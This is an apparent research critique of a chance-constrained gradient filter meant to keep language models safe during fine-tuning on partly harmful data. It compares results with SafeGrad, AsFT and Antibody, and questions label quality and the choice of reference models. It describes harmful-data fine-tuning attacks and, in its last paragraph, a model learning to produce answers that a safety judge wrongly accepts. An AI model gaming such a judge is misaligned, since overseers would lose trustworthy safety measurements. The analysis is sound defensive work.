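Some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Qwen-3.5-4B scores 1.000 on AG News before fine-tuning and gets worse with training. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as correct if it contains the right label, so a model that mentions all four topics might pass every time. On GSM8K, plain fine-tuning lowers the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-9B from 0.380 to 0.300, less than half of what the 4B model achieves. In *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), the older Qwen-2-7B reached 0.647 on GSM8K after similar training. The cap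 of 256 tokens per answer may explain the 9B model's low scores, because it could cut off a solution before its final number.

### Smaller shares of harmful data

On SST-2 and AG News, the filter's HS changes little as the share of harmful data grows. On SST-2, it rises from 0.311 to 0.340 as the share goes from 5% to 50%, while plain fine-tuning's HS rises from 0.425 to 0.546. The filter has the lowest HS of all the methods at every share on both tasks.

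GSM8K is less tidy. Each cell in the table gives HS followed by accuracy, again for Qwen-3.5-4B, whose reference model scores 0.350 and 0.170.

| Harmful share | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Gradient filter | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.470 / 0.665 | 0.415 / 0.623 | 0.386 / 0.395 | 0.367 / 0.153 |
| 10% | 0.510 / 0.665 | 0.418 / 0.600 | 0.389 / 0.382 | 0.366 / 0.133 |
| 25% | 0.605 / 0.660 | 0.461 / 0.588 | 0.404 / 0.380 | 0.369 / 0.137 |
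| 50% | 0.637 / 0.633 | 0.495 / 0.542 | 0.360 / 0.267 | 0.348 / 0.138 |

At the three lower shares, the filter's HS is above the reference model's by 0.036 to 0.054, or 25 to 38 prompts. Oddly, the strongest attack, at 50%, does the least harm, but the average there may combine two kinds of run. In the comparison with the primal–dual method, a single filtered run on GSM8K ended with an HS of 0.303 and an accuracy of 0.140. Entesari and Fazlyab don't state whether this run was also one of the three seeds in the main experiment. If it was, the other two averaged an HS of 0.389 and an accuracy of 0.331. Accuracies of 0.14, 0.33 and 0.33 would give the reported standard deviation of 0.110.

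If this reconstruction is right, one run stayed safe but learned no maths, and two learned some maths but exceeded the reference model's HS. Those two runs closely resemble the results at lower shares. So whenever a model trained with the filter learned the task, harm rose somewhat above the reference level.

The comparison with SafeGrad therefore depends on the limit set for HS. The filter would meet a limit of 0.41 at all four shares of harmful data, while SafeGrad would not meet it at any of them. With a limit of 0.42, SafeGrad would also qualify at 5% and 10%, where its accuracy is about 0.6, compared with less than 0.4 for the filter. The two limits differ by less than the sampling error. A developer who expects little harmful data might well prefer SafeGrad on this task, but one who expects a lot might not.

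The filter may not have to give up so much accuracy. Yi and colleagues measured how strongly the two gradients oppose each other. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.09 with half the data harmful, and −0.16 with only harmful data. At the boundary of a constraint, the filter keeps a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the progress on the task, which is more than 99% for a cosine of −0.09. If the gradients in the GSM8K experiment opposed each other about as weakly, the conflict between maths and safety would explain very little of the lost accuracy. The oversized corrections from batches of ten safety examples seem a more likely cause, and using larger batches would be an easy way to test this.

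A more informative comparison would vary the strength of each defence and plot HS against accuracy. AsFT and SafeGrad each have a weight that trades one for the other, but Entesari and Fazlyab copied the settings for competing methods from the original papers wherever they could. They chose the settings for their own filter after a sweep on one of the test configurations. I doubt this way of choosing settings affected the filter's results much, since the settings they used weren't the best in the sweep, but it may have affected the results for the competing methods.

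For example, *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty weight of 1 with a learning rate five times as high. Across harmful shares from 0 to 20%, the method averaged an HS of 4.1% and matched the accuracy of plain fine-tuning. This suggests that AsFT can learn a task under suitable settings. It doesn't contradict the later result, because the model and the source of harmful data were different.

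Booster's result also differs between papers. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues with 20% harmful data, it cut HS from 23.9% to 9.1% on GSM8K, but here it does worse than no defence. Vaccine did poorly in both papers.

### The missing count of violations

Entesari and Fazlyab don't report the share of violations for any trained model, only HS. So the experiments show that the filter reduced harmful answers, but not whether it met its constraint, even on the 5,000 training examples.

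HS also can't replace a count of regressions, because two models with the same HS can fail on different prompts. Counting the prompts that only the fine-tuned model answers harmfully would measure regressions, and the data for this count must already exist.

The other missing experiment is the same filter with a limit on mean degradation. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the chance constraint and how much from filtering gradients at all. SafeGrad limits an average and does worse on harm, but it differs from the filter in too many other ways to serve as a control. The filter's published setting also works as a limit on an average, that of the positive degradations, so no method in the experiments constrains the tail alone.

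The sweep over settings on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2 gives some indirect evidence, though with only one result per setting. Raising the tolerated share α from 0.01 to 0.2 should allow twenty times as many violations, yet HS hardly changed. Entesari and Fazlyab describe this as robustness. It could equally mean that α barely affects the outcome, which would be a drawback because α is meant to let the developer choose how much risk to accept.

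The 90th percentile of harm probability is more responsive to the settings. It rose at every step as α increased (0.704, 0.707, 0.723, 0.730) and as τ increased from 0 to 0.2 (0.676, 0.691, 0.704, 0.707, 0.723). If the settings had no effect, the chance of results falling in increasing order would be 1 in 24 for the four values of α and 1 in 120 for the five values of τ. The settings therefore probably affect the worst answers, though only slightly.

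With β = 1, the reference model fails the constraint at the start, and meeting it would make typical safe responses more than twice as likely. HS was 0.303, compared with 0.320 for the published setting. Either training did not reduce the loss enough to meet the constraint, or it reduced the loss substantially with almost no effect on behaviour. The final safety loss would distinguish between these explanations, but it was not reported.

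Entesari and Fazlyab also say that their filter consistently does best on the upper percentiles of harm probability. This is roughly true on SST-2 and AG News, where SafeLoRA is about level with it, but not on GSM8K, where SafeLoRA's 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles are lower (0.720, 0.826 and 0.947, compared with the filter's 0.780, 0.876 and 0.977).

### When safety training makes a model less safe

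A weak reference limits what the filter can preserve. On two of the three models, the safety stage made the reference worse than the model as downloaded:

| Model | HS as downloaded | HS of the reference | HS after filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.340 to 0.360 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.434 | 0.546 | 0.536 to 0.548 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.553 | 0.786 | 0.776 to 0.794 |

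For Llama, the filter preserves a model that gives harmful answers to nearly four prompts in five. It ranks as the best or second-best defence on every task, yet the resulting model is still much more harmful than the publicly available one. Results are mixed even for Qwen-3.5-4B, the successful case. The safety stage lowered its median harm probability from 0.365 to 0.296 but made its worst answers worse, raising the 95th percentile from 0.824 to 0.867.

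The safety data may be the cause. Ji and colleagues labeled a pair safe if the answer posed no risk in any of their 14 categories, whether or not it was a refusal. They argue that a good assistant should often steer the user in a better direction instead of declining. But the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model than Llama-3.1-8B. Training on them may teach Llama to engage with dangerous requests without teaching it the caution to do so safely.

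Some of the labels are probably wrong, too. In the larger release of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the safety label 82% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 10% if each annotator errs independently and equally often in both directions. In the smaller release, each pair had one annotator and 43% were labeled safe. At the same error rate, about 14% of the pairs labeled safe would be unsafe, or about 700 of the 5,000 examples, and for each of these the constraint would protect the probability of a harmful answer. The true number could be quite different, since annotators may disagree about borderline cases instead of making random mistakes.

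Other researchers used actual refusals. *Representation Noising* (2024) paired every harmful question with a safe answer generated by Llama-2-7B-chat and checked by a classifier. Yi and colleagues took their safety examples from that collection and started from instruction-tuned models without an extra safety stage. In their SST-2 tests, SafeGrad kept HS between 3.3% and 4.4% with 5% to 25% harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and its HS was only 2.05% after plain fine-tuning on clean maths data.

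These scores can't be compared directly because the studies used different models and often different judges. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B had an HS of 0.399 on BeaverTails after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, lower than the 0.553 that Entesari and Fazlyab measured for the untouched instruction-tuned version. But the gap between 2% and 79% is large enough to make the choice of safety data a plausible cause. An obvious next experiment is to run the filter with refusals as the safety data, or to use the downloaded model as the reference and skip the safety stage.

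### Starting from a safer reference

In one experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab tried a better reference, using Antibody, a two-stage defence by Nguyen and colleagues. In the first stage, Nguyen and colleagues train the model to refuse and move it to a region where small parameter changes barely affect the loss on harmful answers. Harmful examples therefore have small gradients, at least at the beginning of fine-tuning. Each first-stage step uses the same kind of closest-direction formula as the gradient filter. In the second stage, they compare the probability of each training response with that of a generic refusal and give little weight to examples where the refusal is more likely. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on GSM8K with 20% harmful data, the first-stage flattening reduced HS from 23.9% to 13.0%, the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and extra training on refusals reduced it to 1.2%.

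Antibody's first stage produced much safer references than the standard one did. For Qwen-3.5-4B, for example, HS was 0.204 instead of 0.350. Entesari and Fazlyab then fine-tuned these references on data that was half harmful, using either their own filter or Antibody's second stage. The table gives HS.

| Model | Antibody reference | Second method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
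| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.204 | Filter | 0.378 | 0.357 | 0.347 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.204 | Antibody | 0.273 | 0.244 | 0.519 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.224 | Filter | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.341 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.224 | Antibody | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.426 | Filter | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.426 | Antibody | 0.470 | 0.508 | 0.721 |

The filter failed to preserve the safety of these references. HS rose by between 0.117 and 0.220 in all nine cases. On Qwen-3.5-4B, starting from the safer reference produced a slightly more harmful model on SST-2 (0.378) and AG News (0.357) than starting from the standard one (0.340 on both).

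The filter compares more favourably with Antibody's second stage. It did worse on the two classification tasks but much better on GSM8K, where, on all three models, its HS after the attack was the lowest Entesari and Fazlyab recorded for any method. On Qwen-3.5-4B it beat AsFT by only 0.001, though its accuracy was somewhat higher. They didn't report results for plain fine-tuning from the Antibody references, so it's unclear how much damage the filter prevented.

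They suggest that a safer reference may need a smaller τ, and conclude that the loss on the safety dataset doesn't fully capture the extra safety from Antibody.

The gap between loss and safety seems the more convincing explanation. Reducing τ from 0.2 to 0 on the standard reference lowered HS by only 0.027, far less than the difference of 0.174 to be closed here on the same model and task. The explanation also has a plausible mechanism. Antibody teaches generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request", while the filter protects the particular BeaverTails answers in the safety dataset. Fine-tuning could make the generic refusals much less likely without increasing Δ, and the filter would then have nothing to correct.

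A third possibility is that training did not enforce the constraint. With ten safety examples per batch, the filter may not have detected in time that Δ had risen well beyond the limit on many examples. The share of violations after training would distinguish between these explanations. If it was below 5%, the loss on fixed responses is a poor measure of safety for these models. If it was far above 5%, the training procedure is at fault, and the chance constraint hasn't really been tested.

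### Constraining the model's own answers

The proposal of Entesari and Fazlyab to constrain a reward model's scores of generated answers would remove the dependence on fixed wording. It would also give the count of violations a usable gradient. Let c(x, y) be the harm score of answer y to prompt x, and call an answer a violation if its score exceeds a limit m. If the model draws its answers at random, then

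∇P(c > m) = E[1{c(x, y) > m} ∇log p(y | x)]

where the average is over prompts and generated answers. The indicator needs no derivative, because changing the parameters changes how often each answer occurs, not its score. Training would reduce the probability of the harmful answers it finds, with no need for a ramp or another majorizer.

Violations are hard to find because the model has to write complete answers at every training step, which takes far longer than scoring fixed ones. When violations are rare, small batches would usually contain none, giving the same zero gradients as before.

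Goel and colleagues have built something similar, though without a chance constraint. During fine-tuning, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, rates the harmfulness of generated answers, and training converts the rating into a number s between 0 and 1. The loss for the batch is

(1 − b) × task loss + b × distance from the reference model

where b rises in a straight line from a minimum at s = 0 to a maximum at s = 1. The judge only sets the weight, so training needs no gradient through the generated text. A second version replaces the judge with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it writes anything, which avoids the cost of generation.

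In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples. Plain fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.3% to 96.9%, while adaptive weighting held it to 3.7%. The data contained no useful task, so a method that prevented all learning would have done just as well. Adaptive weighting also doesn't let the developer specify a tolerated share of harmful answers.

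A developer adding such a limit would have to choose between an absolute and a relative one. The Llama reference model already exceeds an absolute limit of 5%, so training would have to bring the model within the limit before it could keep it there. A relative limit would require several answers to each prompt from both the reference model and the fine-tuned model. In either case, the developer should evaluate the finished model with a different judge from the one used in training, because the model may learn to produce answers that the first judge wrongly accepts.
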